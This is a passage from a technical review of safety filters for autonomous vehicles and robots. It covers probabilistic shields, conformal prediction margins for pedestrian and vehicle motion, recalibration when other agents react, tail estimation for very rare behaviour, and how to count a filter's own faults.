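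Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action whose risk lies somewhere between 10 and 30 percent when the limit is 20 percent. A robust shield blocks the action, while an optimistic one allows it. There is an argument for allowing it during training, because a shield that blocks too much prevents the learner from gathering the data that would narrow the interval, but this argument is much weaker on a public road.

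The budget-based shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues is also robust in this sense. They tested it on small simulated problems, including versions of Pac-Man, with intervals estimated from 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action. The robust shield met its safety target whenever they could construct it, though with few samples the intervals were sometimes too wide for any shield to exist. A shield that used the best single estimate of each probability often earned more reward but frequently missed the target with small and moderate samples. Each measurement used only 15 test episodes, repeated for three training runs, so the experiments could reveal large violations but not rare ones. The evidence for low failure probabilities is the proof, which depends on the intervals containing the true values, and they set the confidence in that at 95 percent.

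Small errors in the probabilities also add up over time. If the model misjudges the probability of any event concerning the next state by at most η at every step, the calculated failure probability over T steps can be wrong by up to ηT. For an hour at ten steps per second, an η of one in a million allows an error of up to 3.6 percentage points.

If the behaviour assumption is that lead cars never brake harder than 8 m/s², a single harder stop violates it, and an observer can count such stops. If the assumption is a distribution, one such stop may be just an unlikely draw, and only a long record can show that hard stops happen too often. Counting violations would then not capture error in the distribution, so the designer has to add an allowance for it.

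### A probabilistic shield in a simulated car park

In *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis from Graz, Cano Córdoba (2025) applied a probabilistic shield to automated valet parking. A controller trained by reinforcement learning followed a planned path through a car park in a realistic driving simulator, and the shield could override its throttle and brake to protect pedestrians. Cano Córdoba built the model of the car by sampling a detailed simulation of a real vehicle at many speeds and pedal positions.

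The pedestrian model is much cruder. At every step, each pedestrian's velocity in each of two directions comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 m/s for adults, 1 m/s for elderly people and 3 m/s for children. Elsewhere in the thesis, a worst-case shield assumes pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s. Adults in the random model exceed that speed in about 61 percent of steps.

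The random model can also understate the danger. A pedestrian's velocity at one step has no influence on the next, so the steps largely cancel out. If a step lasts one second, an elderly pedestrian's movement across the car's path over four seconds has a standard deviation of 2 metres. Someone who keeps walking at 1 m/s covers 4 metres, and the model gives a probability of only about 2 percent to getting that far in that direction. Cano Córdoba acknowledges the missing inertia but considers it a smaller problem at walking speeds. It seems a serious problem when a pedestrian is deliberately crossing in front of the car.

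The shield allows an action if, after it, the best achievable probability of avoiding a collision over a fixed number of steps is at least λ times what it was before the action. Like the δ-shield's test, this one starts afresh at each step, so the permitted losses can compound. With λ = 0.99 and 20 steps before a fixed deadline, the test would guarantee only 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent, of the best achievable probability of avoiding a collision.

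Each nearby pedestrian has a separate shield, and an action must satisfy all of them. As with the pairwise guarantees for several cars, such an action may not exist. This never happened in Cano Córdoba's experiments, since braking hard is nearly always safe at parking speeds.

The experiments compared the shield with an automatic emergency brake in 20 arrangements of pedestrians, each lasting 20 seconds. Adding the shield to the emergency brake cut the time the brake was active from 19 to 8 percent. The ride was smoother with the shield alone than with the emergency brake alone. Average jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was 0.65 m/s³ with the shield and 1.00 m/s³ with the brake, although it varied widely between runs. The average distance to the pedestrian was about the same, at 4.1 metres with the shield and 4.2 with the emergency brake.

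These results are good evidence that a probabilistic shield can brake earlier and more gently than an emergency system, but they don't measure the shield's failure probability. The thesis reports no collision counts, on the grounds that every scenario was designed to end in a collision unless a safety system intervened. Even 20 runs without a collision would rule out only collision rates above about 14 percent per run, at 95 percent confidence.

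## Learning limits on other agents' movements from data

Cano Córdoba's shield relied on a hand-picked distribution of pedestrian speeds, and a failure probability computed that way is only as accurate as the distribution. Conformal prediction instead uses a trajectory predictor's errors on recorded trajectories to set a safety margin that holds with a stated probability, whatever distribution the errors follow. The margin is still valid if the predictor is poor, but it is wider.

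### From past errors to a safety margin

For a car that has to pass a pedestrian, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train a predictor on some of the recorded trajectories. From a pedestrian's recent positions, it computes a position for each step of the next few seconds.
2. Run the predictor on n held-out trajectories, which played no part in the training. Score each one by the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any step.
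3. Choose an acceptable failure level α. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the k-th, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Call this score q.
4. Draw a circle of radius q around each predicted position of the new pedestrian.
5. Plan a path that stays outside all the circles, plus whatever clearance the car needs.

The circles serve the same purpose as the reachable set R(t) in a predictive filter. With 99 held-out trajectories and α = 0.05, k is 95. If the 95th smallest score is 0.8 metres, a new pedestrian stays within 0.8 metres of the prediction for the whole window with at least 95 percent probability.

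To prove this, we rank the new pedestrian's still unknown score together with the n old ones. If nothing distinguishes the new trajectory from the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The chance that it is among the k smallest is therefore at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

If k is larger than n, there is no k-th score to take. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, set the margin to infinity in that case, which is the usual convention. An infinite margin is valid but useless, since the car could not go anywhere. A finite margin requires

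**n ≥ 1/α − 1**

The minimum number of held-out trajectories is 19 for α = 0.05, 999 for 0.001, and 99,999,999 for 10⁻⁸. At that minimum, the margin equals the largest error in the data, so a single odd trajectory determines it.

The promised 95 percent is an average over the held-out data sets that the engineer might have collected. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) gives the distribution of the true coverage for one particular data set. With 19 trajectories and α = 0.05, the formula gives a 13.5 percent chance that the true failure level is above 0.10, twice the intended value. With 999 trajectories, that level will usually be between 0.036 and 0.064.

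The guarantee also holds only on average across situations. If one pedestrian in ten is a child, a margin that fails for 3 percent of adults and 23 percent of children still meets a 5 percent limit overall.

If the car always finds a plan outside the circles and follows it, it can hit the pedestrian only if the pedestrian leaves the circles. So α bounds the probability of a collision during the window, as δ did in the earlier probabilistic guarantees. The bound can be very loose, because most pedestrians who leave the circles don't walk into the car.

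### An early conformal safety filter

Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann (2023), in *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments*, put such margins into a safety filter for a robot moving among other simulated agents. They trained the filter, itself a neural network, to stay close to the learned policy's path while keeping out of the circles. They set α to 0.01 for a whole run.

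With four other agents, the unfiltered policy collided in 49 of 1,000 runs, and adding the conformal filter reduced this to 10. Timeouts fell from 14 to 8, but the average time to the goal rose from 7.5 to 8.3 seconds. A version of the filter that assumed normally distributed errors was more cautious and took about 10 seconds. For a more conservative policy, the conformal filter lowered collisions from 3 to 2 and timeouts from 27 to 15.

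Ten collisions in 1,000 runs match the 1 percent target, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent. The match also doesn't support the guarantee, because the experiment had too little data for the guarantee to apply. Strawn and colleagues divide the allowed failure probability of 0.01 among the 80 steps of a typical run, so each step gets 0.000125. A finite margin at that level requires 7,999 held-out trajectories, and they had 1,000. If they had divided the 0.01 among only the seven steps of a single prediction, 699 would have been enough, but the guarantee would have covered 0.7 seconds instead of eight. A trained network may also fail to keep out of the circles, as they acknowledge. The experiment does show that error-based margins can make a policy much safer, even without the guarantee.

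### When the car's own driving changes the data

The proof assumed that the new trajectory and the old ones are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. The assumption fails if, for example, the old trajectories were recorded in a quiet suburb and the new one comes from outside a football stadium.

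This assumption can fail even in ordinary traffic. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) finds that prediction errors in three public driving datasets switch between a low-error and a high-error mode. The share of the high-error mode ranges from 5.9 to 42.3 percent, depending on driving context and predictor. Suppose an engineer calibrates a margin where the share is 5.9 percent, and the margin fails 5 percent of the time, always in the high-error mode. Where the share is 42.3 percent, the same margin would fail about 36 percent of the time if its failure rate within that mode stayed the same.

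A safety filter makes the movements of people around a car harder to learn from data, because it changes how the car drives and people react to that. Suppose engineers record pedestrians in front of a car that always slows down early. The pedestrians cross at a steady pace, so the prediction errors are small and the filter's safety margin, which is based on them, is narrow. The car can then pass closer and faster. Pedestrians now hesitate, jump back or run, and the errors measured earlier no longer match how they move. If the engineers record new data and widen the margin, the car drives differently again, and the pedestrians' behavior changes too.

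Strawn and colleagues assumed that their robot did not affect the other agents. To check this, they grouped test trajectories by how close the agents came to each other and compared the prediction errors. The errors looked nearly the same in three of the four groups and somewhat different in the fourth, which had the largest distances and the fewest trajectories. This is a weak check because it compared different distances under the same robot policy, whereas switching on a filter changes the policy.

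Some methods adjust the margin continually during operation, but they typically limit only the average failure rate over time, so they do not guarantee that the next encounter is safe.

### Carrying the guarantee over to a new policy

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, keep the guarantee valid by changing the policy in small steps and paying for each change with extra margin. They work in episodes. In the first one, the car uses a radius so large that it is safe for any policy the car might adopt. After many runs, the engineers compute q from the errors they recorded under that policy. They then choose a new radius r and a new policy that satisfy

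**r ≥ q + β · (largest change in any action)**

If the new policy changes each of the car's actions by at most some amount, the pedestrian's position at any time in the window changes by at most that amount times the constant β. The errors under the old policy plus this allowance therefore cover the pedestrian's behaviour under the new policy, even before the car has used it.

The new radius depends on the new policy, which itself depends on the new radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues either search for the smallest radius that satisfies the inequality, or assume that the planned actions change by at most L for each metre of change in the radius. With κ = βL below 1, the second route leads to simple formulas. If the measured q is smaller than the old radius, the new radius is

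r_new = (q + κ · r_old)/(1 + κ)

In a quadcopter simulation, the first radius was 8 metres, q was 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/(1 + 0.6), or 3.82 metres. If q is larger than the old radius, the radius must increase by more than the difference between them, because changing the policy may itself make the errors worse.

The weak point is β, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive from limits on how strongly the car's actions affect its own path, how strongly the pedestrian reacts to that path, and how one reaction carries over into the next step. These effects multiply over time. For the pedestrian in their simulation, with 50 steps and the car never closer than 0.8 metres, the formula gives a β of roughly 190. Changing the car's speed by 0.01 m/s would then require 1.9 metres of extra margin. They also allow β to be estimated from data, which could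 give a far smaller value, but the guarantee then depends on that estimate.

The derivation also assumes that people react smoothly, so that a small change in the car's approach leads to a small change in their path. Pedestrians at a kerb often violate this assumption because they decide either to cross or to wait, and a small difference in the car's speed can change that decision. Two pedestrians who differ only in that decision may be several metres apart a few seconds later. No finite β covers a sudden jump, and a very steep but smooth reaction requires a very large β.

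In the simulation with a car and a pedestrian, the pedestrian moved away from the car, and the predictor was deliberately designed to ignore this reaction. The failure level was 0.1, with 1,000 runs per episode. The radius shrank from its large starting value to about 0.78 metres, and the pedestrian stayed inside the circles at least 90 percent of the time, as intended. With recalibration after each episode but no allowance for the change of policy, the pedestrian was almost never inside the circles in the early episodes. Calibrating only once gave a radius of about 0.54 metres and failed almost completely. The pedestrian left the circles by moving away from the car, which makes these failures less alarming, but they show that actual coverage can be far below a nominal 90 percent when people react.

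The quadcopter test had five other aircraft with learned policies. The radius fell from 8 metres to about 1, and the guarded quadcopter made better progress to its goal. But no method had any collisions, even those without a valid guarantee. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other aircraft had learned to avoid collisions among similar aircraft, so they hardly changed their behaviour. Zero collisions in an episode's 100 test runs rules out only collision rates above about 3 percent. The proof that the radius settles also requires κ below one third. This test used 0.6, but the radius settled anyway, and the safety proof does not need the stricter condition.

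The method would be slow on a real road because each episode needs many runs of the same situation under the same plan. Each episode's guarantee also has a 5 percent chance of failing because of unrepresentative data, which allows for an average of one such failure every 20 episodes.

### Recalibrating until the behaviour settles

Binny and Dixit also recalibrate repeatedly, but without an allowance such as β. They deploy a controller, record how all the agents behave, compute new margins, and move the old margins most of the way towards the new ones. They stop when the margins hardly change. The conformal guarantee applies only at that point, because the data then come from the same behaviour that the margins produce.

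The process provably settles if each pass shrinks the difference between margins. Suppose two starting margins differ by 1 metre. If everyone's behaviour changes in response and the new margins differ by only 0.5 metres, the next pass reduces the difference to 0.25 metres, and so on. If people react so strongly that the difference grows, the process may never settle.

The results below come from simulated vehicles. With two vehicles, only one used a margin, and the target was for at most 15 percent of positions to fall outside the predicted regions. With three vehicles, all of them used margins, and the target was at most 10 percent.

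| Method | Vehicles | Collisions | Positions outside the regions | Goal reached without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 2 | 43.0% | – | 57.0% |
| Calibrated once | 2 | 0% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| Recalibrated | 2 | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |
| Recalibrated, predictor retrained | 2 | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% |
| No margin | 3 | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 3 | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated | 3 | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
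| Recalibrated, predictor retrained | 3 | 0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

Margins calibrated only once were far too cautious with two vehicles, where they sometimes led to deadlock, and far too optimistic with three. Other agents' reactions can therefore make old margins either too cautious or unsafe. Recalibration came much closer to the 10 percent target in both cases, although with three vehicles it still missed slightly unless the predictor was also retrained. When Binny and Dixit ran the three-vehicle recalibration for longer, the margins started to change again, so the earlier stopping point was not stable.

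When a machine operates among real people, it also matters how cautiously it starts. Binny and Dixit start with no margin, and the controller collided in 43 percent of runs that way. Engineers would therefore have to run the early rounds in simulation and hope that simulated people react like real ones. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues start with a very cautious car and a guarantee for every episode, which makes more sense on a road, provided that β is right.

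### When conditions change for other reasons

People's behaviour also changes with traffic density, visibility and local habits. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, address such changes when the machine can observe a quantity that tracks them. They train a generative model to produce realistic prediction errors for each value of that quantity. During operation the machine measures the quantity, generates matching errors and computes its margin from them. It then widens the margin to allow for differences between the generated and real errors. For example, if each real error is at most 0.2 metres larger than its generated counterpart, widening the margin by 0.2 metres is enough.

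One test used a simulated corridor with two moving obstacles and ten variants of the obstacles' behaviour. The generative model's training data came from only five of these variants. A margin from a single fixed set of recordings led to frequent collisions when the vehicle planned its path only once. Margins based on generated errors without the extra allowance also led to some collisions. With the allowance, the vehicle was almost always safe and the margins met their 90 percent target in all ten variants. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even where the margins were too small, so a low collision count doesn't prove that a margin is valid.

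Generating 500 to 1,000 errors kept the computation under half a second per step. That may suit a slow robot, but a car at 20 m/s travels up to 10 metres in that time. The method also doesn't account for other agents' reactions to the ego vehicle, which Rahaman and colleagues leave for future work.

A generative model learns about rare behaviour only from its training data, so although a computer could generate 100 million errors overnight, they would not solve the problem of α = 10⁻⁸. If the model underestimates the probability of large errors by one in 10,000, the margin can fail that often, however many errors the computer generates.

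### Behaviour that occurs once in 100 million windows

The experiments above used failure levels between 0.01 and 0.15. Cheng and colleagues argued in 2021 for levels of 10⁻⁸ or lower, and also tested whether data could support levels that low. They used highD, a drone-recorded dataset of human-driven vehicles on German highways, and compared how often cars left a predicted region with how often the model predicted they would.

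The test was designed to make prediction as easy as possible. For each test trajectory, the training data included cars in similar traffic whose paths stayed within two feet of it for the first two seconds. The models were also given the lane each car was heading for. A prediction counted as wrong only if the car left the predicted region within two seconds, because a real planner would have made a new prediction by then. In practice, a predictor has only one of these advantages, frequent replanning.

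Normal distributions, which many neural-network predictors use for their uncertainty, worked tolerably down to a probability level of about 0.01. Below that, their probabilities for rare events were often off by several orders of magnitude. Mixtures of up to four normal distributions were no better at low levels. The regions were also impractically large. At five standard deviations, the region around a car extended into the neighbouring lanes, because a few cars swerve without warning.

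Cheng and colleagues then tried quantile regression, which assumes no particular distribution and looks for the smallest region that contains the required share of trajectories. It did better than the normal distribution at levels above 0.1 but became unreliable as the level fell, because almost no data lay outside the region. Ten times as much data made the method accurate at a level ten times lower. Extrapolating this trend to a level of 10⁻⁸ gave a data requirement of trillions of kilometres of driving, compared with the roughly 5 trillion kilometres that all cars and trucks in the United States drove in 2018.

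The conformal minimum is much smaller. A car at 30 m/s travels 300 metres in ten seconds, so 100 million such trajectories amount to 30 million kilometres. The two figures are not directly comparable, because conformal prediction can provide one margin for all traffic, whereas Cheng and colleagues fitted a region to each kind of situation and required its failure rate to be accurate. A single margin based on 100 million trajectories would be as wide as the largest error among them. The freezing robot problem would then recur, because the ego vehicle would have to allow for the worst unannounced swerve in the data every time it passed another car.

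Even 100 million is a minimum, because an engineer needs about 300 million trajectories to be 95 percent confident that the error exceeds the largest recorded one no more than once in 100 million windows. The simpler formula that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use for their confidence statement would require about 15 quadrillion per episode, because its allowance for sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data.

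Other methods ran into similar limits. Cheng's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems*, which describes the experiment more fully, reports that scenario optimisation, which draws a region around all the recorded samples, reached a level of only about 10⁻⁴ with 40,000 trajectories before the computation became impractical. Generative predictors must generate at least 100 million samples to certify a level of 10⁻⁸, which would have taken more than a day per prediction at the speeds of the time. Faster computers will shorten this time, but they won't correct a model that has learned the wrong distribution.

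Cheng and colleagues argue that a better algorithm would not greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Any method that draws a boundary around all but a share δ of trajectories solves a classification problem, and a result from learning theory implies that the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/δ. However, this result applies to methods that must work for every possible distribution. A method that assumes something about the shape of rare behaviour can need fewer examples, but the assumption may be wrong.

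Adding a second predictor of human behaviour doesn't help much either, because both will fail to predict a driver who swerves without warning. Redundancy helps more with sensors that fail independently. If each of two such sensors misses an obstacle once in 10,000 times, both will miss it once in 100 million.

### Replacing statistics with limits on behaviour

Cheng and colleagues conclude that designers should stop treating people as purely random and instead build on the rules people follow when they interact. In their example, two cars meet and each chooses one of three manoeuvres. They crash if both choose the same one. If past data show that other drivers choose the second or the third often enough, a planner that treats the other driver as random must choose the first to be more than 80 percent safe, however inconvenient that is, and even when the other driver is plainly about to do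 something else.

The proposed alternative is an assume-guarantee contract with learned parts. The designer learns from data which actions are expected, which are reasonable and which are merely feasible. The contract then states which of these sets a driver must keep to, given what the driver has signalled. For example, a driver who has signalled that a merging car may go first must not then speed up and hit it. The data define normal yielding, and the contract excludes violations like this one, which are too rare to measure from data.

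This argument is a convincing account of how to build a filter that can drive, but it only partly solves the problem of reaching 10⁻⁸. Crashes caused by a driver who pretends to yield now count towards P(F and not A), as with any narrower behaviour assumption. This makes the estimate easier, because engineers can count how often drivers break a stated rule instead of finding the exact boundary of rare behaviour in every situation. But they still need about 100 million windows to observe an event that happens once in 100 million.

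### Estimating the tail from less extreme events

Later work on driving behaviour supports the objection to normal distributions. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) finds that classic models describe ordinary driving well but systematically underestimate rare, high-risk behaviour such as harsh braking. It proposes a power law for both human and automated vehicles. The two distributions differ greatly far from the average. Deviations of more than six standard deviations are over a million times rarer than deviations of more than three under a normal distribution, but only eight times rarer under a simple power law with an exponent of 3.

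If such a law holds, though, engineers could estimate very rare behaviour from moderately rare behaviour, which Cheng and colleagues considered out of reach for purely data-driven methods. Extreme value theory provides a general way to do this. For a wide class of distributions, the errors above a high threshold u follow approximately a generalised Pareto distribution:

**P(error > y) ≈ P(error > u) · (1 + ξ(y − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)**

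Here σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ sets its shape. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible error. If ξ is zero, the tail falls off exponentially, and if ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law. Pasche and colleagues fit this formula to the held-out scores and calculate a finite margin where ordinary conformal prediction would give an infinite one.

Suppose an engineer has 10,000 scores, of which 100 are above 1 metre, and that σ is 0.3 metres. The margin then depends on ξ as follows:

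| Shape ξ | Margin for α = 10⁻⁴ | Margin for α = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.1 m | 3.2 m |
| 0 | 2.4 m | 5.1 m |
| 0.2 | 3.3 m | 23 m |

With 100 scores above the threshold, the usual estimate of ξ has a standard error of about 0.1, so an estimate of 0.05 would be compatible with every row. A level of 10⁻⁴ is about the lowest that 10,000 scores can support without extrapolation, and there the engineer could use the largest margin and the car could still drive. At 10⁻⁸, the required margin could be anywhere from the width of a car to the width of a motorway.

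Pasche and colleagues account for this uncertainty by using the upper end of a confidence interval for the margin. The chance that the interval is wrong counts towards α, so for α = 10⁻⁸ the interval may be wrong only about once in 200 million times, a rate too low for anyone to check. They applied the method to flood forecasting, where it improved on ordinary conformal prediction, but not to driving. The review *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) adds that the method's coverage is asymptotic (it approaches the target level as the data grow) and depends on assumptions about the tail. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees its coverage with any amount of data, though the margin may be infinite.

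The evidence for extreme value methods is stronger when engineers want an overall collision rate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes work by Åsljung and colleagues, who measured how critical ordinary car-following situations were in recorded driving and extrapolated to collisions. Their estimates agreed with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than a direct statistical test. This weakens the claim that engineers must observe a rare event many times before they can estimate its frequency. But an overall rate doesn't give a filter the margin it needs around a particular car, because the rate can be right even if the prediction for a car about to cut in is badly wrong.

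## Counting the filter's own faults

The earlier illustration supposed that the filter departs from its specification once in a million hours. To estimate P(not W) properly, engineers have to list the ways a filter can go wrong and find a rate for each. The filter's proof can't supply these rates, because it assumes correct inputs and working brakes.

### An agent unseen or misplaced

A filter can't leave room for a pedestrian it hasn't detected. In July 2026, US regulators were investigating about 3.2 million Teslas over nine crashes, one fatal, in which glare, fog or dust had degraded the cameras, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the news site Electrek. The crashes involved Tesla's driving software, not a separate safety filter, but a filter using the same cameras would have had the same problem.

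*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) notes that networks can be wrong with high confidence, so a network's confidence score is a poor warning of its errors. In logs, a missed agent typically appears as an object first detected at close range, or as a track that vanishes and returns. To find agents the software never detected, engineers need a second sensor or people to label the recordings.

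Some detectors have a range within which they provably work. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a classical lidar detector that always finds an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. The detector is then guaranteed to find a 0.6-metre-high obstacle only within 40 metres. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² can stop in that distance from at most 64 km/h. The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles don't move towards the car, so a lidar dropout still counts towards P(not W).

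For learned perception, *GUARDIAN* (2026) computes bounds on a network's output over a range of inputs, so the filter can allow for the worst estimate. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) instead enlarges obstacles by a conformal margin for estimation error, and proves that the true state stays safe over a fixed period with probability at least 1 − α.

A monitor can also watch for perception faults and trigger the fallback. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) bounds the probability that such a monitor misses a fault by δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV, where δ is the miss rate the designer chose, n is the number of recorded faults used for calibration, and TV measures how much faults in service differ from the recorded ones. With 99 recorded faults, the middle term alone is 1 percent. TV is harder to estimate because the recordings don't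 include kinds of fault that haven't happened yet.

### A wrong or late inference of intent

A belief-space filter tracks the physical state and the probability of each intention the other agent might have. Once an intention becomes improbable enough, the filter stops guarding against the actions that go with it. This gives the policy more freedom, but the guarantee fails if the other agent then takes one of those actions. The failure counts as the filter's fault if the designer's original behaviour assumption included that action.

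Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, simulated a car that didn't know whether a person crossing the road was walking or riding a Segway, or which of nine places the person was heading for. The person followed a policy that was trained to cause failures and learned to move ambiguously. In 1,000 trials, the belief-space filter kept the car safe 94.3 percent of the time, compared with 77.7 percent for a learned filter that ignored beliefs.

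In a larger test of 20,000 trials, most failures happened when the inference was wrong. It was wrong in 475 trials, and 338 of those (71 percent) ended in a collision or with the car off the road. Only 100 of the other 19,525 trials (0.5 percent) ended that way. Hu then trained a classifier to predict where the inference would work and used the filter only there. Failures fell from 438 to 107 in 20,000 trials, and the certified limit on the failure probability fell from 2.66 to 0.79 percent per ten-second run.

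The classifier rejected about 4.7 percent of starting states, where a human or a more cautious filter would have to take over. A full estimate has to include the risk in those cases. The certified figures also apply only to this simulated opponent. It was unusually hostile, so ordinary pedestrians would probably cause fewer failures, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

Engineers can find inference faults in logs by checking whether each action another agent took was among those the filter was guarding against at the time. They should count every exception, including those that didn't lead to a crash.

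### Late alarms and weak brakes

At 20 m/s, an extra 0.2 seconds of delay lets the ego vehicle travel another 4 metres before it brakes. In the earlier example, with a 25-metre gap and a lead car braking at 8 m/s², this delay would make the ego vehicle hit the stopped lead car at about 6 m/s. Timestamps from the sensor reading to the brakes taking effect show such delays. The proof relies on the longest delay, so the average matters little.

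An alarm can also come too late because the monitor detects the danger too slowly. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for robots controlled by networks that turn images and instructions into movements. In one setting, each monitor raised its alarm too late for recovery in more than half of the episodes where both the time of the alarm and the time recovery became impossible were known. Recovery often became impossible early, so slow detection doesn't explain all of these late alarms.

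The same tests show how a monitor can look better than it is. All 262 failures were runs that timed out after 220 steps, so a monitor could score well just by reacting to a run's length. Correcting for run length lowered one monitor's score from 0.979 to 0.637, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The fallback can fail too. Suppose the filter assumes braking of 5 m/s² but a wet road allows only 4 m/s². A car travelling at 20 m/s that relies on stopping within 40 metres will hit a stationary obstacle at about 32 km/h. The wet road is less of a problem when the car is following a moving car, because that car also brakes less sharply. If both cars can brake at 4 m/s², a gap of just over 10 metres is enough.

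Ordinary logs rarely reveal weak brakes, because a car on a wet road can still meet a gentle braking command. Engineers need full-braking tests on wet surfaces and with worn tyres.

### A safety function that is only approximately right

A neural network that approximates the value function V from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability may give an unsafe state a positive value. Training reduces the residual, the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the equation that defines V. But a small residual at the training points doesn't prove that the network is accurate everywhere. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (Liu, 2026) shows that, for related equations, a residual bound verified throughout a region limits the error.

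Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, prove such a bound for reachability. If the network's error at the final time T is at most ε₁ and its residual is at most ε₂ everywhere, then at time t the true value differs from the learned one by at most

**ε = ε₁ + ε₂(T − t)**

A filter can then treat a state as safe only if its learned value exceeds ε. To certify the two limits, a solver searches for a point that breaks them. If it finds one, the network trains further on examples near that point. If it proves that none exists, the bound holds.

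Solanki and colleagues tried this on a system with only a position and a speed, using a network with 16 neurons. They certified an ε of 0.243, which is large for a function that equals −0.5 at the centre of the starting set. The final proof took about an hour and a half, and larger networks are harder for the solver. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) verified functions for nine benchmark tasks, but the proofs don't cover errors in a learned model of the machine's motion.

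*Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations* (2026) derives similar bounds for failure probabilities. The error can again grow in proportion to the time remaining. A residual of 0.0001 per second allows an error of 0.001 over ten seconds, which is far too large for a target of 10⁻⁸.

Testing sampled states is easier than proving a bound for all of them. The filter can raise its threshold above the highest learned value of any unsafe state, but *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) notes that a few outliers can then make the safe set very small. It proposes allowing some failures and accepting a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. If N simulated runs produce no failures, the failure probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − β, provided that (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. Bounding the failure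 probability at one in a million with 99.999 percent confidence takes about 11.5 million runs without a failure, which may be feasible in simulation.

*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) makes explicit that this probability refers to states drawn at random from the learned safe set. A policy doesn't visit states at random, and it may keep steering into the rare ones where the network is wrong. A guarantee based on sampled states can therefore depend on the policy, unlike a proof that covers every state.

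### A limit on bad time steps is not a limit on collisions

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the filter while it runs. After each step, their filter compares the predicted safety value with an updated one based on the next observation. If the prediction was too optimistic by more than the current margin, the filter becomes more cautious:

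αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 after such an error and 0 otherwise, α is the target share of errors, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. A lower αₜ means a wider margin.

In the long run, the share of steps with errors approaches α. Over any run of T steps, the number of errors can exceed αT by at most (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ)/λ. With λ = 0.05 and a starting level of 0.2, that is 17 errors. At ten steps per second and a target of 0.2, the guarantee allows up to 7,217 errors in an hour. Even with a target close to zero, it would allow about 17. One error might be enough for a collision, but the car may also recover from many, so the guarantee puts no useful limit on the probability of a collision.

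In a simulated navigation task with movable obstacles, the learned safety value was negative in about 140 of 1,000 steps with a fixed threshold and 20 with the adaptive one at α = 0.1. The robot reached fewer goals with the adaptive threshold, 0.80 per run instead of 1.16. The drop in negative steps is a clear improvement, but it was measured by the learned safety value rather than by the number of collisions. If a learned model fails to represent an obstacle at all, its successive predictions may still agree with each other, and the filter may not detect the error.

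### A bound that holds for any policy

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* combines the filter's faults in one bound. At each step, the filter computes a set of states that probably contains the true one. It should allow only actions that are safe in every state in this set, and it uses the fallback if the policy proposes anything else. Over a whole run,

**P(failure) ≤ Γ + Σεₜ + η**

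- Γ limits the probability that the true state is ever outside the computed set, for instance because the filter missed a pedestrian.
- εₜ limits the probability that the actions allowed at step t include one that is unsafe in some state in the set.
- η limits the probability that the design-time safety argument fails, for instance because the brakes are weaker than assumed.

If none of these three things happens, every action is either safe in the true state or comes from a fallback that works. A failure therefore requires at least one of them, and its probability is at most their sum. (η can also include the risk that a probabilistic guarantee permits and violations of the behaviour assumption. The sum for P(F) already counts these in its other terms, so engineers should leave them out here.)

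As long as the policy can't bypass the filter, the bound doesn't depend on which policy is used, because each limit has to hold for every possible policy, even one that knows the true state and picks the worst action allowed. This requirement is hard to meet because perception errors recorded under a cautious policy don't establish Γ for an aggressive one that drives closer to other cars.

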